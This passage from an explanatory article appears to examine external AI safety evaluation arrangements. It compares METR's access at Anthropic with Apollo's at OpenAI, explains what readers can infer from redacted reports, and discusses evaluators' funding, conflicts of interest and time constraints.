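OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

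Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation file. Whoever is right, an employee who has read only the news might reasonably decide to avoid evaluators. A list of approved employees could help by clarifying who has permission to talk. But permission alone may not reassure people, because Korbak says that speaking to METR was his job. Approved employees would also need to know which subjects they may discuss, and someone outside their chain of command would need to hear any accusation that they said too much.

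### The two schemes compared

METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the most detailed that either company's evaluators have made public.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Access | METR can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Apollo gets material for four agreed claims, covering certain models and periods |
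| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo can talk to approved staff and suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Control of publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions; first-tier evaluators need its approval | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and must attest to uncorroborated staff accounts |
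| Disclosure of redactions | METR can describe them and dispute the reasons | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and what readers can check |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better suited to finding problems nobody thought to put in the contract. METR's staff might come across an incident report while looking for something else, whereas Apollo would have to show that the report bore on one of the four claims. OpenAI has the clearer rule about what Apollo may say when a redaction leaves readers with too little evidence.

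### What readers can infer from a redacted report

A company can withhold evidence from the evaluator, which leaves the evaluator with less basis for a conclusion. It can also show the evaluator the evidence but keep it out of the published report. This redaction may not change the evaluator's confidence, but it gives readers less reason to share it.

Suppose evaluators review 100 models, 50 of which have a serious problem. They find the problem in 40 of those 50 and never raise a false alarm. The companies black out every serious finding, as well as harmless trade secrets in half of the other 60 reports. What readers can infer then depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say about the redactions.

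| What evaluators may disclose | What readers see | Share of models with a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 reports that mention no problem | 50% |
| Whether the company made redactions | 30 reports without redactions | 17% |
| | 70 reports with redactions | 64% |
| Whether a redaction affects the conclusion | 60 reports without a warning | 17% |
| | 40 reports with a warning | 100% |

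If evaluators can disclose nothing, readers learn nothing from the reviews. If evaluators can say only that a company made redactions, readers will also suspect the 25 companies that had no serious problem and redacted only to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can say whether a redaction matters can clear those companies and warn readers about the other 40.

Real companies are unlikely to redact every serious finding, and neither Anthropic's terms for METR nor OpenAI's for Apollo would allow it. Even with a warning, readers would know only that the published evidence did not fully support the conclusion, not what the problem was.

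Specific disclosures are more useful than general reassurance. METR redacted parts of its GPT-5 evaluation, and its researcher Sato listed them: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR, but they could see that the missing material was fairly limited.

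For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose before METR wrote the public version. This lets the evaluator decide what to argue, but a company could still block disclosure of the facts that matter most.

Evaluators may also soften a report even when nothing is redacted. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions. Evaluators could help readers judge such changes by giving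 a draft to an independent body before the company comments on it.

### Money and people

METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to models. Its donors include individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

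Accenture, a consulting firm, has far more money for this work than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, so METR's $71 million would cover about two months of that spending.

Anthropic is therefore a major funder of the firm that will evaluate it. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

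Being funded by donations doesn't make METR fully independent either. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide.

Evaluators are also short of time. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI offered SecureBio five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, and that SecureBio got four, although it had already reduced the scope of the work.

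The embedded teams have more time but are still small. Apollo's six people will do about two person-years of work over four months. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's team at Anthropic will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

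Evaluators have good reason to say in their reports what they did not examine. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and other limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

More money would pay for larger teams, but the companies would still decide whom to let in and for how long. METR takes no fee from them but still depends on their permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that this would change only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they should be.
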